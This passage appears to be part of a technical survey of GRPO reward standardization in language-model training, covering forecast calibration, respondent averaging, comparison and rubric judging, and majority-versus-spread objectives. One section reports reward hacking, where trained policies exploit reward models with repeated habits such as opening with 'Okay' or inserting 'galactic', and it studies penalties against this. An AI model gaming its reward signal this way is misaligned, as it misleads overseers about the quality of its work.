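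p · (r(q, 1) − μ₁) / σ₁ + (1 − p) · (r(q, 0) − μ₀) / σ₀

Here r(q, 1) and r(q, 0) are the rewards for q when the event does and does not happen, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the policy's average rewards in the two cases. The true advantage is the same expression without the two divisors. If σ₀ is larger than σ₁, the penalty for a confident forecast that turns out wrong gets too little weight.

When the policy spreads its forecasts evenly between 0 and 1, the two standard deviations are equal and the standardized advantages are close to correct. When the forecasts gather above one half, σ₀ becomes larger than the other standard deviation because ln(1 − q) changes faster than ln q in that range. In calculations with a true probability of 0.7, Bereket and Leskovec found that GRPO began to overrate bold forecasts when the policy concentrated around 0.7, and did so even more when the policy was nearly certain.

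A simple calculation shows how this feeds on itself. If the forecasts lie close together around a value m, σ₀/σ₁ is about m/(1 − m). The update then pulls the policy towards the forecast that would be honest if the odds of the event were

p/(1 − p) × m/(1 − m)

If the true probability is 0.7 and the forecasts are already at 0.7, these odds are 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44, or a probability of 0.84. Once the forecasts reach 0.84, the same formula gives 0.93. Unless p is exactly one half, the forecasts keep moving toward the end of the scale, which matches the extreme forecasts in the simulation.

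Changing the scoring rule does not remove the bias. Bereket and Leskovec calculated a similar pattern for the Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between forecast and outcome, and they expect it for proper scoring rules in general. Under any smooth proper rule, a small change to an honest forecast must leave the average reward unchanged, so the change in reward if the event happens, weighted by m, must cancel the change if it does not, weighted by 1 − m. The reward is therefore m/(1 − m) times as sensitive to the forecast when the event does not happen as when it does. This ratio is the same for all smooth proper rules, which supports their expectation.

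*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) had already tested GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation when training a model to forecast events. It gave a similar reason for removing the division. Overconfidence brings many small gains and a few very large losses, and the division shrinks the large losses that should make the model more cautious.

### Questions with more than two possible outcomes

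An election with five candidates needs a probability for each. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to such questions. They prove that, with standardization and a very large group, the update pulls the policy towards a distorted forecast, in which the probability of outcome k is proportional to

(true probability of k) / (σₖ + ε)

Here σₖ is the standard deviation of the policy's rewards when outcome k occurs. The distorted forecast equals the true one only if these standard deviations are the same for every outcome. Suppose the true probabilities of three outcomes are 50%, 30% and 20%, and ε is negligible. The effect then depends on how the rewards vary:

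| Standard deviations for the three outcomes | Forecast that the update favours | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 50%, 30%, 20% | None |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 | 67%, 20%, 13% | Too confident |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 33%, 33%, 33% | Too cautious |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 | 38%, 46%, 15% | Wrong favourite |

Overconfidence is therefore only one possible result. Ye and colleagues prove that it occurs when more likely outcomes have smaller standard deviations. The standard deviations change as the policy learns, so the distorted forecast changes too. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) derives the same kind of weighting for image generators with randomly varying rewards.

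Ye and colleagues tested the division on GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model. The model searched dated news articles and forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket, with 16 attempts per group. They trained it with two scoring rules and measured its Brier score on later events. When an event has several possible outcomes, this score runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in a wrong outcome.

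| Reward used in training | Brier score with division | Brier score with centring alone |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.779 | 0.687 |

The untrained model scored 0.731, and giving every outcome the same probability would score 0.771. Training with the log-likelihood reward and division left the model slightly worse than a forecaster with no information. In the run with the Brier reward and division, 121 of the 3,188 forecasts were unusable and received the worst score, which accounts for about half of the gap in that row. On forecasts valid in both runs, centring alone still did significantly better with either reward.

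As in the gene task, the differences in accuracy were not significant. Both runs with division did worse because their stated probabilities were too extreme, so the other two distortions remain theoretical. The proof also assumes that every attempt in a group has the same evidence, but these agents ran their own searches and found different articles.

### One respondent's answer as the answer key

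With opinions, the recorded answer depends on which person happens to be asked. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, measured this variation in film recommendations on Reddit. On average, 5.3 people answered each request, and 88% of the suggested titles came from only one person.

An existing method, Rank-GRPO, turns each of these respondents into a separate training example. For each example, the policy writes eight lists of 20 films, and each film earns 1 if that respondent named it and 0 if not. The algorithm then standardizes the rewards at each position across the eight lists. Li and colleagues found that the choice of respondent caused 85% of the variance in the advantages. In 55% of the comparisons, all eight lists got the same reward, so the policy learned nothing. When a film earned 1 if any respondent had named it, this happened in only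 12% of comparisons.

The most direct remedy is to average the reward over all the respondents. If two of five people named a film, drawing one respondent gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4, so the reward has a variance of 0.24, while the average is always 0.4. Li and colleagues prove that, if the divisor does not depend on the group's rewards, averaging leaves the expected update unchanged and never increases its variance. The respondents have already answered, so averaging requires no further calls to a judge.

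They tested the prediction by averaging over different numbers of respondents while training a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. The scores below are recall, the percentage of a respondent's films that appear in the model's list:

| Respondents averaged | 1 | 2 | 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed divisor | 23.5 | 24.0 | 24.7 | 24.9 |
| Group's standard deviation | 24.0 | 24.3 | 24.7 | 23.7 |

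Recall rose with every increase in the number of respondents when the divisor was fixed, but when the divisor was the group's standard deviation, recall rose only until there were four respondents and then fell.

### How division magnifies a single vote

According to Li and colleagues, the fall likely happened because averaged rewards can be very small fractions. Suppose one of eight lists contains a film that one respondent in 40 named, and the other lists contain nothing that anyone named. The rewards are 0.025 and seven zeros. Standardization gives the first list an advantage of +2.65, the same as if all 40 respondents had named the film. Rewards of 0 and 1 do not have this problem because their standard deviation in a group of eight is always between 0.33 and 0.5, unless all eight rewards are equal.

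In one run with this combination of averaging and division, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters diverged after about 850 steps. Its measured drift from the reference copy rose from 0.6 to 47, and its answers grew from 150 tokens to more than 400. The same model remained stable when trained on one respondent at a time with the same division.

Later runs were much better. Li and colleagues added a control on the length of the lists, drew every request equally often instead of once per respondent, and trained the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model three times. Recall on the test set averaged 22.4, level with their preferred method. They conclude that the 40-fold magnification describes a worst case. But one of the three runs had a brief spike in drift even larger than the Llama model's, and they scored that run at a checkpoint from before the spike. They had also changed the model, so the length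 control may not be what prevented another collapse.

The paper's preferred method avoids fractions by giving a film a value of 1 if any respondent named it. Over 2,000 steps, the 2-billion-parameter model's recall rose from 15.4 to 22.5 with this method and to 21.0 with Rank-GRPO. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, the method needed 25% to 53% as many steps to reach the level that Rank-GRPO reached in 2,000. When training continued until neither method improved, the final difference was usually not significant. Less noise should produce this pattern, because it speeds up learning without changing what the model can learn.

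Here, with averaged rewards and equal sampling of requests, dividing by the group's standard deviation gave a final recall 0.6 points higher than dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This does not conflict with the forecasting experiments, because a list of films contains no probabilities that could become overconfident.

Counting an answer as a full success if any respondent voted for it suits recommendations, where an unusual suggestion may be as good as a popular one. It would be useless for questions about whether people approve of an act, since nearly any act has at least one supporter in a large enough pool.

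### Estimating how many people would approve

None of these experiments tested moral questions, so applying their results to moral opinion is an inference. Suppose a model must estimate the probability that a person approves of an employee who reports a colleague's petty theft, and 70% of the pool would approve. Each training example uses one person's answer, and the reward is the log-likelihood the model gives that answer. This is the same as the case of the event with a probability of 0.7, except that the outcome is a respondent's answer. Under GRPO, the estimate should move towards 99%, while the estimate for an act that 30% approve of should move towards 1%. The model would present a divided public as almost unanimous, and a test of whether it can name the majority view would not detect the fault. A weak drift penalty might not prevent this, since Bereket and Leskovec used one in the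 gene task.

Centring without division should remove the bias even with one respondent per example. Another option is to average the rewards over several respondents before standardizing them. The table shows what this does to a group of two with estimates of 0.7 and 0.9, if respondents are random draws from the pool:

| Respondents per example | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that 0.9 earns more than 0.7 | 70% | 49% | 34% | 17% | 15% |
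| Expected advantage of 0.9 | +0.40 | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.66 | −0.70 |

Three respondents are enough to clearly favour the honest estimate in this case, but distinguishing between closer estimates requires more. With five respondents, an estimate of 0.75 still beats 0.7 in 53% of cases.

The averaging has to come before the division by the standard deviation. Li and colleagues also tried the opposite order. They computed standardized advantages for each respondent separately and then averaged them, which raised recall by 0.9 points over Rank-GRPO. For estimates of approval, that order would keep the bias. If seven respondents approve and three disapprove, the estimate of 0.9 would get seven advantages of +1 and three of −1, which average +0.4 again.

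These remedies apply to a model that states a percentage. If the model must answer "approve" or "disapprove" and earns 1 for matching the respondent, always giving the majority's answer earns the most, with or without division. A later section discusses whether a model should answer that way.

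## Scoring by comparison, ranking or rubric

A judge can score each answer on its own, compare answers in pairs, rank the whole group, or check each answer against a list of criteria. GRPO can use any of these results as rewards. But the advantages differ depending on the method, even when the judge's opinion of the answers is the same.

### Four ways to score one group

Suppose the policy writes four condolence letters. Letter A is the best, B and C are equally good, and D is poor. A judge who sees this correctly could report it in any of these ways:

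- **Marks.** The judge gives the letters 8, 7, 7 and 4 out of 10.
- **Win rates.** The judge compares all six pairs. A letter's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins, with a tie counting as half a win. A wins all three, B and C each beat D and tie with each other, and D loses all three, so the rates are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.
- **Ranking.** The judge reads all four letters at once and puts A first, B and C level, and D last. This implies the same win rates. A knockout bracket is a cheaper way to rank by pairs. If A beats B, C beats D, and A beats C in the final, the letters have 2, 0, 1 and 0 wins.
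- **Checklist.** A letter earns two points for naming the person who died, one for sharing a memory and one for offering help. A does all three, B leaves out the offer, C leaves out the memory, and D only gives the name. The totals are 4, 3, 3 and 2.

Standardization turns these results into the following advantages:

| Method | A | B | C | D | Judge calls, 4 answers | Judge calls, 8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
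| Marks | +1.00 | +0.33 | +0.33 | −1.67 | 4 | 8 |
| Win rates, ties allowed | +1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 | 6 | 28 |
| Win rates, no ties (judge picks B over C) | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 | 6 | 28 |
| Ranking in one call | +1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| Knockout bracket | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 | −0.90 | 3 | 7 |
| Checklist of three criteria | +1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 | 4 or 12 | 8 or 24 |

Only the marks show that D is much further from B than B is from A. In the bracket, B scores as low as D because it met A in the first round. B and C are equally good, but they get advantages of opposite sign when the judge has to choose between them. On the checklist, naming the person has no effect because all four letters do it, and B and C tie although they have different strengths. The checklist needs the larger number of calls if the judge checks one criterion at a time.

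### Whether judges compare better than they mark

Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, tested three of these methods on descriptions of simulated spacecraft landings. Two Gemini models marked 2,046 descriptions from 0 to 10, ranked them in groups, and compared some of them in pairs. The simulator's own reward supplied the correct order. In the accuracy figures, a tie counts as half right:

| Judge | Marks | Ranking | Pairs | Pairs with tied marks |
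|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

Ties account for much of the difference. The stronger judge gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so half of the pairs got equal marks, whereas its rankings tied only 2.7% of pairs. Among the pairs it marked differently, its marks put 61% in the right order, which is closer to the ranking's 65.7%, although these pairs were probably easier than average.

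Comparing was 10 to 15 points more accurate than marking when two landings clearly differed, but every method was close to chance when they were nearly equal. Overall accuracy was low partly because the judges' instructions did not mention one of the simulator's rules, which withheld the landing bonus from craft that were standing still with their engines firing slightly.

Yu then trained a policy from a judge's rankings and also required the craft to finish on the left half of the pad. Before training, the judge had picked the left landing in 98% of left-against-right pairs, but in the first test every attempt in all five runs ended in a crash. An untrained policy nearly always crashes, so the judge was mostly comparing one crash with another, and the descriptions left out the speed of impact. After Yu added speed and leg contact to the descriptions, the craft finished on the left in 99%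 of the attempts that did not crash. But it landed in only 27% of attempts, compared with 92% when Yu supplied exact comparisons. The judge was right on 53% of pairs of nearly equal crashes. A team should therefore test its judge on answers from the untrained policy as well as on the distinction it hopes to teach.

Errors on close pairs do less damage than errors on clear ones. When Yu made 25% of exact comparisons wrong at random, the final score fell from 262 to 70, but it fell only to 258 when the same share of errors fell mainly on close pairs. With a bias towards whichever item came first, the score was still 250, because random presentation order spreads that bias evenly over the answers.

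Win rates also don't measure how much better one answer is than another. Yu describes an action that earns 1 point nine times in ten and loses 20 points otherwise. It beats an action that always earns 0 in 90% of comparisons, although its average is −1.1. Standardized rewards led to the same wrong choice in all 20 of Yu's runs, and centred rewards led to the right one. Comparisons are therefore poorly suited to advice that is usually slightly better but occasionally disastrous.

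### Comparing answers with a fixed reference

A judge can also compare each answer with one reference answer, which takes only one call per answer. *QUEST* tried this on the suspicion that a judge with nothing to compare against leans towards high scores. Nearly every report then lost to the reference, which a stronger model had written, so the rewards collapsed towards zero. Comparisons within a group cannot collapse this way, because every win is another answer's loss and the average win rate is therefore always one half.

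Their final method keeps the reference but records the size of the difference. The judge reads both reports and marks each from 0 to 10 on every criterion. If J is a report's weighted total, the score is

J(report) / (J(report) + J(reference))

The developers then convert the score to one of five rewards: 1 for a score of at least 0.5, 0.75 for at least 0.475, 0.5 for at least 0.45, 0.25 for at least 0.425, and 0 below that. If the reference totals 0.80, a report totaling 0.72 scores 0.474 and earns 0.5, while one totaling 0.73 scores 0.477 and earns 0.75.

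The developers chose coarse steps to make the reward less sensitive to small fluctuations, but this works only when a fluctuation does not cross a boundary. If a fluctuation lifts one report from 0.5 to 0.75 while the other seven stay at 0.5, standardization gives that report an advantage of +2.65, ignoring a smaller reward for accurate citations. Reports also begin to tie at the top score once most of them match the reference. Reinforcement learning with this reward greatly improved the model's scores on open-ended research, but the developers did not train with the alternative scoring methods, so it is unknown how much the scoring method contributed.

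### The win-rate remedy for illusory advantages

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) use the term "illusory advantage" for the full-size advantages that standardization creates from tiny score differences. They observed the problem while training FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model, with groups of eight images. One reward model gave similar images almost the same score, and its scores kept rising during training while the images became unnaturally dark. With another, image quality collapsed around step 160 and the colours became oversaturated.

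Their remedy replaces scores with win rates. A model that compares two images picks the better one in each of the 28 pairs, with no ties allowed, and the reward for image i is

wᵢ = (number of images that i beats) / (G − 1)

GRPO then standardizes these rates as usual. The researchers measured how well the images followed 600 detailed prompts, with Gemini-2.5-Pro as the grader, and also ran GenEval, a separate test of the same ability:

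| Reward | Detailed prompts | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| Scores | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| The same scores converted to win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Win rates from direct comparisons | 69.5 | 70.5 |

The pictures also scored higher on three measures of visual quality not used in training. The researchers call the switch to relative comparison the key stabilizing factor. Converting the old scores to win rates greatly reduced the drift towards dark images, but it accounted for only 0.7 points of the 5.8-point gain on detailed prompts. The rest came with a different reward model that compares images directly, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of comparing images from the quality of that model. With groups of eight, computing rewards took 7 seconds per training step, up from 3.

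Converting scores to win rates changes the pattern of the advantages. A consistent order of eight answers always gives advantages of ±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22, so a single unusual score can no longer lead to an advantage of +2.65. That limit may explain why the conversion slowed the drift. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the wider range of rewards that win rates produce, but standardization removes any difference in overall spread, so this cannot be the reason.

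### When the answers are equally good

Scoring by win rate without allowing ties forces the judge to pick a winner even when two answers do not differ. In a group of eight, each answer takes part in seven comparisons, and the average number of wins is 3.5. No answer can win exactly 3.5 comparisons, so the eight answers can never all tie. Even if the judge picks each winner at random, standardization gives the resulting scores the same total weight as a correct ranking of eight very different answers. The illusory advantage therefore remains and now affects every group of equal answers.

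Centring the scores without dividing by their standard deviation reduces the effect of random judgements. If the judge decides by coin toss, the total squared advantage is on average a third of what a consistent ranking would produce, because random wins partly even out. A consistent but irrelevant preference, such as one for longer letters, still gets full weight.

Allowing ties lets the judge report that two answers are equal, but this helps little if the run also divides by the standard deviation, so ties work best with centring alone. Suppose the judge correctly declares 27 of the 28 pairs tied and picks a winner by mistake in the last one. The winner then has a rate of 4/7, the loser 3/7 and the others 1/2. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the winner and loser advantages of +2 and −2. Centring alone gives them +0.07 and −0.07, compared with ±0.50 for the best and worst answers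 in a full ranking.

Another option is to compare each pair twice, once in each order, and count conflicting verdicts as a tie. This takes 56 calls for a group of eight, removes a pure position bias, and halves the variance that independent random errors add to the win rates. The ranking becomes more reliable when the answers differ in quality, but when they are equally good, dividing by the group's standard deviation scales the remaining errors back up to full size.

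To test robustness, Wang, Li and colleagues reversed 10% of the verdicts at random. The score on detailed prompts fell from 69.5 to 67.9, still well above the result for ordinary scores. This shows that the method tolerates errors in groups whose images differ, but not what happens in groups with no real differences to learn from.

### Scaling each criterion before adding

A checklist can record more than a single mark, and it fixes the weights in advance, whereas a judge's implicit weights can shift from one answer to the next. But if accuracy has a maximum of 100 points and politeness a maximum of 10, the total mostly reflects accuracy. A method called GDPO avoids this by standardizing each criterion within the group before adding:

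Aᵢ = Σₖ wₖ · (sᵢₖ − mean of criterion k) / (standard deviation of criterion k)

Here sᵢₖ is answer i's score on criterion k, and wₖ is the criterion's weight. Each criterion's influence then depends on its weight, regardless of its scale.

The drawback appears when a criterion is nearly constant. Suppose four answers differ widely in accuracy but are equally polite, and the judge gives the least accurate one an extra point for politeness by mistake:

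| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Politeness | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Advantage from the totals | −1.17 | −0.65 | +0.39 | +1.43 |
| Sum of separately scaled criteria | +0.39 | −1.02 | −0.13 | +0.76 |

With separate scaling, the least accurate answer gets a positive advantage because of one mistaken point. A longer checklist makes this more likely, since many criteria are nearly constant within a group. A team can reduce the risk by giving each criterion its own noise floor, or minimum divisor.

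Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, stretch scores within the group in a different way. If every answer passes a set threshold on a criterion, they rescale the scores to run from 0.5 to 1. If every answer fails, the scores run from 0 to 0.5, and if some pass and some fail, they run from 0 to 1. The threshold keeps the best answer in a failing group from earning full credit. If all four answers in a group pass with raw scores of 0.91, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99, their scores become 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 1, so a gap of 0.08 grows to 0.5.

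The method also gives zero reward to any answer that fails an essential criterion or gets only partial credit on two essential criteria. This rule can be harsh when combined with stretching, which leaves only the best answer in the group with full credit on a graded criterion. An answer with raw scores of 0.98 on two essential criteria therefore earns nothing if other answers scored 0.99 on both.

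Yu, Wang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images. Its average scores over 15 benchmarks were 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 with rubric rewards on three training sets, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 with right-or-wrong rewards. They did not test the stretching alone, and they chose each run's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks.

Where possible, the judge only extracts a value from the answer, and a program compares it with the correct one. The judge cannot see the image or, for these criteria, the correct value. When the researchers showed it both, it wrongly credited 15.7% of criteria in answers that never stated a conclusion, up from 11.5%. For answers designed to fool the judge, the rate rose from 18.0% to 22.4%.

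### Weighting criteria by what they reveal

The points on a checklist usually express importance, but an important criterion may not separate the answers in a group. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* treats each criterion as a question in an exam, with a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the criterion separates good answers from poor ones. An answer of quality z meets the criterion with probability

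Φ(a(z − b))

where Φ is the normal distribution function from the earlier noise formula. The reward is the value of z that best explains the answer's full pattern of verdicts, starting from a normal distribution of quality. A small network predicts a and b from the wording of the prompt and criterion, and the run updates it as new verdicts arrive.

Suppose three criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 and equal discrimination, and quality has a prior standard deviation of 1. An answer that misses only the hardest criterion has an estimated quality of 0.34. An answer that misses only the easiest has an estimate of 0.25, because failing an easy criterion is stronger evidence of poor quality. If each criterion were worth the same number of points, both answers would get the same total. A criterion that every answer meets can also change the gaps between the quality estimates, but it would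 not change the gaps between point totals.

When used to train a 4-billion-parameter model on four datasets, this reward raised the average share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points compared with ordinary rubric points. With two other base models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1. Each condition had only one training run, so this is weak evidence that the reward improves answers. The reduction in judge calls is more convincing. The run could skip half of the criteria by first checking those likely to reveal the most about the current answers, and still come within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with full judging.

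When the researchers corrupted the verdicts on a subset of criteria, the method's advantages stayed closer to the error-free ones than those from a simple count of criteria met. The simple count did slightly better when errors affected all criteria equally or favoured long answers.

The model assumes that every criterion is a sign of one shared quality. That may suit a medical answer, but in a condolence letter, brevity and detailed memories can conflict. A weight based on discrimination measures how strongly a criterion indicates the shared quality rather than how much the criterion matters. A safety warning, for example, may matter greatly and still be weak evidence of the quality of the rest of the answer.

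### Comparing answers on every criterion

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, combine comparisons with a checklist. A judge compares every pair of answers on each criterion, with ties allowed, and the win rates form a table with one row per answer and one column per criterion. The program gives more weight to criteria whose win rates vary widely and less to those that largely repeat another criterion, then combines these weights with the importance set in advance. It builds an imaginary best answer from the highest weighted value in each column and an imaginary worst answer from the lowest. The reward is

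(distance from the worst) / (distance from the worst + distance from the best)

Unlike a weighted average, this formula favours balanced scores among good answers and uneven scores among poor ones. With two equally weighted criteria on a scale from 0 to 1, an answer that scores 0.8 on both gets a reward of 0.80, while one that scores 1 and 0.6 gets 0.74. Among poor answers, one that scores 0.2 on both gets 0.20, while one that scores 0.4 and 0 gets 0.26.

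Shen, Liu and colleagues compared many scoring methods by training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same prompts with groups of eight:

| Scoring method | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | WildBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall mark (GRPO) | 63.9 | 33.1 | 60.2 | 62.0 |
| A mark per criterion, scaled separately (GDPO) | 67.6 | 33.0 | 60.3 | 61.6 |
| Matrix built from marks | 72.3 | 36.9 | 60.4 | 61.8 |
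| Tournament (ArenaRL) | 76.0 | 34.8 | 61.9 | 61.7 |
| Ranking from pairs | 83.1 | 40.9 | 60.4 | 61.6 |
| Matrix built from comparisons | 85.4 | 41.2 | 61.8 | 63.7 |

On average, the comparison matrix beat overall marks by 8.3 points, and it beat the same matrix built from marks by 5.2. About 90% of its lead over overall marks came from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, both of which compare answers with those of a reference model. On the other two benchmarks it gained less than two points. A separate 35-billion-parameter Qwen model judged the answers in both training and testing, so part of the gain may reflect that judge's preferences when comparing answers.

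Dr. GRPO, which centres overall marks without dividing by their standard deviation, averaged 52.9, below GRPO's 54.8. This is evidence against centring alone, although Dr. GRPO also dropped the drift penalty and weighted long answers differently. The matrix method standardizes its final rewards, so a stray verdict in a group of equal answers still gets full weight.

The full matrix took 112 judge calls per group and 2 billion judge tokens over the run, compared with 8 calls and 0.07 billion tokens for marks. Judging all the criteria for a pair in one call reduced this to 28 calls and 0.52 billion tokens, and lowered the average score by only 0.8 points.

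### Preferences that go round in a circle

Suppose three readers rank three letters, A, B and C. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Each reader's ranking is consistent, but the combined votes form a cycle, since two of the three readers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Giving each letter a single score can't reproduce these majority preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

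Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, use a preference model that can represent such circles. The model gives each answer several pairs of numbers, one pair for each dimension of quality. If the pairs for answers i and j are (aᵢ, bᵢ) and (aⱼ, bⱼ), the comparison on that dimension is

bᵢaⱼ − aᵢbⱼ

Swapping the answers reverses the sign. If the pairs are points on a circle of radius 1, the result is the sine of the angle between them. Three answers spaced 120 degrees apart therefore each beat the next by 0.87.

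For each dimension, the training method averages an answer's results against the rest of the group and standardizes these averages. It then adds the standardized averages across dimensions, with weights that depend on the prompt. If the preferences form a perfect cycle, every answer's average is zero, so the cycle itself provides no training signal. Any benefit must come from scoring several dimensions separately.

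The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with three dimensions and groups of eight answers. The model won 56.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval after adjustment for answer length. GRPO with an ordinary reward model, trained on the same preference data, won 41.9%. With only one dimension, the new method won 44.2%, so most of the gain came from using more than one. Scaling all dimensions together instead of separately lowered the win rate by about 4 points and lengthened the average answer from 1,600 to 2,104 tokens. This comparison is the best direct evidence for separate scaling, though it comes from a single base model and an automated judge.

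A monitor also tracks each dimension's share of the variance. If the shares move too far from their starting values, it reduces the weight of any dimension whose share has grown and strengthens the drift penalty. This added 3.7 points after three passes over the data and 8.7 after five. The researchers acknowledge that the method cannot recover a quality that the preference model misses, and that separate scaling amplifies the model's existing biases.

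### Penalties for habits that a reward model favours

Reward models that give one score remain common, and a policy can learn to exploit them. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, add penalties during training for the habits that emerge. Their method, Dynalize, works as follows:

1. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers, along with their scores and whether each had a positive advantage.
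2. It describes at most one new undesirable habit that the reward model seems to favour. The habit must appear in answers to at least two prompts.
3. A smaller model checks every new answer for all the habits on the list.
4. The reward is the reward model's score minus 0.5 for each habit found.
5. The program removes a penalty from the list once the sampled answers no longer trigger it.

They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on two tasks, with groups of 16 and centred advantages without division. One reward model came from psychologists' preferences between counselling replies, the other from readers' preferences between stories. Separate benchmarks measured the quality of the results:

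| | Counselling, best | Counselling, end | Stories, best | Stories, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark results fell. By the end, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Similar habits appeared in the model's written reasoning, which the reward model never scored. Retraining the reward model on the habits Dynalize had found did not prevent the problem, and the penalties still helped after the retraining.

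The penalties have to be introduced early, while some answers in a group still avoid the habit. If all 16 stories in a group contain "galactic", each loses 0.5, and subtracting the group's mean reward to compute the advantages cancels the penalty. On questions of taste, the language model that writes the penalties also becomes another judge, since it decides which habits are undesirable. Readers from the chosen pool should therefore review the list of penalties, or the run may remove a style that many of them like.

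## Deciding whether the model should learn the majority view or the spread of views

When people disagree, the answer with the highest average reward may be one that many of them reject. Suppose 60% of the chosen pool think an employee should report a colleague's petty theft, and 40% think not. The model answers "report" or "don't report" and earns 1 if a randomly chosen member of the pool agrees. If it answers "report" with probability q, its average reward is

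0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

Always answering "report" earns 0.60, while matching the pool's split earns 0.52. Training therefore pushes q towards 1, even if everyone states their view accurately and the gradient is exact. Asking more people or sampling larger groups only makes the updates more precise. Dropping the division by the standard deviation fixed overconfidence in stated percentages. It does not help here, because the objective itself favours the majority answer.

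### Where GRPO settles

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out which policy GRPO settles on when the loss includes the drift penalty. They leave out clipping. Every answer that the settled policy still gives satisfies

π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − a(y)/β)

Here π_ref is the reference copy, β is the weight of the penalty, and a(y) is the average advantage of answer y when the rest of the group comes from the same policy. Group size determines what a(y) measures:

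- In groups of two, it is the chance that y scores higher than another of the policy's answers, minus the chance that it scores lower.
- In very large groups, it is the expected reward of y minus the policy's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards.

Ordinary preference training gives a different formula, π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). The difference comes partly from the penalty. DeepSeek designed GRPO's penalty to estimate the usual measure of drift, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages over the policy's answers. But Vojnovic and Yun show that the penalty's gradient is that of the reverse divergence, which averages over the reference copy's answers. The reverse divergence grows without limit as the policy's probability of giving one of the reference copy's answers approaches zero, so it protects rare answers more strongly.

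Dividing by the standard deviation weakens this protection. As the policy's answers become more alike, their rewards usually vary less, and dividing by a smaller number has the same effect as lowering β.

The formulas can be applied to the 60/40 example. Suppose the reference copy already answers "report" 60% of the time and β is 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun give as the default in a widely used training library. GRPO then settles on these probabilities of "report":

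| Reward for an answer | Groups of two | Very large groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if one random member agrees, with a new member for each answer | 93% | 96% |
| Share of the whole pool that agrees | 98% | 99.97% |

Ordinary preference training with the same β would settle at 99.6%. Averaging over respondents made stated percentages more accurate, but here it makes the collapse more complete. In a group of two, an answer with 60% support always scores higher than one with 40%, so standardization gives a narrow majority the same advantages as a unanimous one.

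A stronger penalty would keep more of the minority answer, but it pulls the policy towards the reference copy's split, which may be very different from the pool's. With groups of two and one pool member per answer, a policy whose reference copy outputs "report" only 10% of the time still ends up outputting it 82% of the time.

### Rewarding a match with the pool

To make the policy match the pool, the reward has to depend on how often the policy gives each answer. A group of answers provides an estimate of that. One suitable reward is

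r = 2 × (share of the pool that gives this answer) − (share of the other answers in the group that are the same)

On average, this equals a constant minus the squared distance between the policy's distribution and the pool's, so the best policy is now the one that matches the pool. In the 60/40 example, matching the pool earns 0.52 and always answering "report" earns 0.20.

GRPO still fails to find it with groups of two. If the two answers differ, "report" earns 1.2 and "don't report" earns 0.8, so the update makes "report" more likely. If they are the same, the group is tied. No group makes "report" less likely, so the policy ends up always answering "report".

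The cause is that centring is safe only if each reward depends on its own answer alone. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* derives what happens otherwise:

1. The aim is to raise the average reward of the whole group. Changing one answer changes its own reward and also the rewards of its groupmates.
2. The true gradient therefore credits an answer with its own reward plus its total effect on its groupmates' rewards. That effect has a weight of +1.
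3. If an answer raises the total reward of its G − 1 groupmates by e, its leave-one-out baseline rises by e/(G − 1) and its advantage falls by the same amount.
4. The effect on groupmates therefore has a weight of −1/(G − 1). Centring only rescales the leave-one-out advantage, so it has the same fault.

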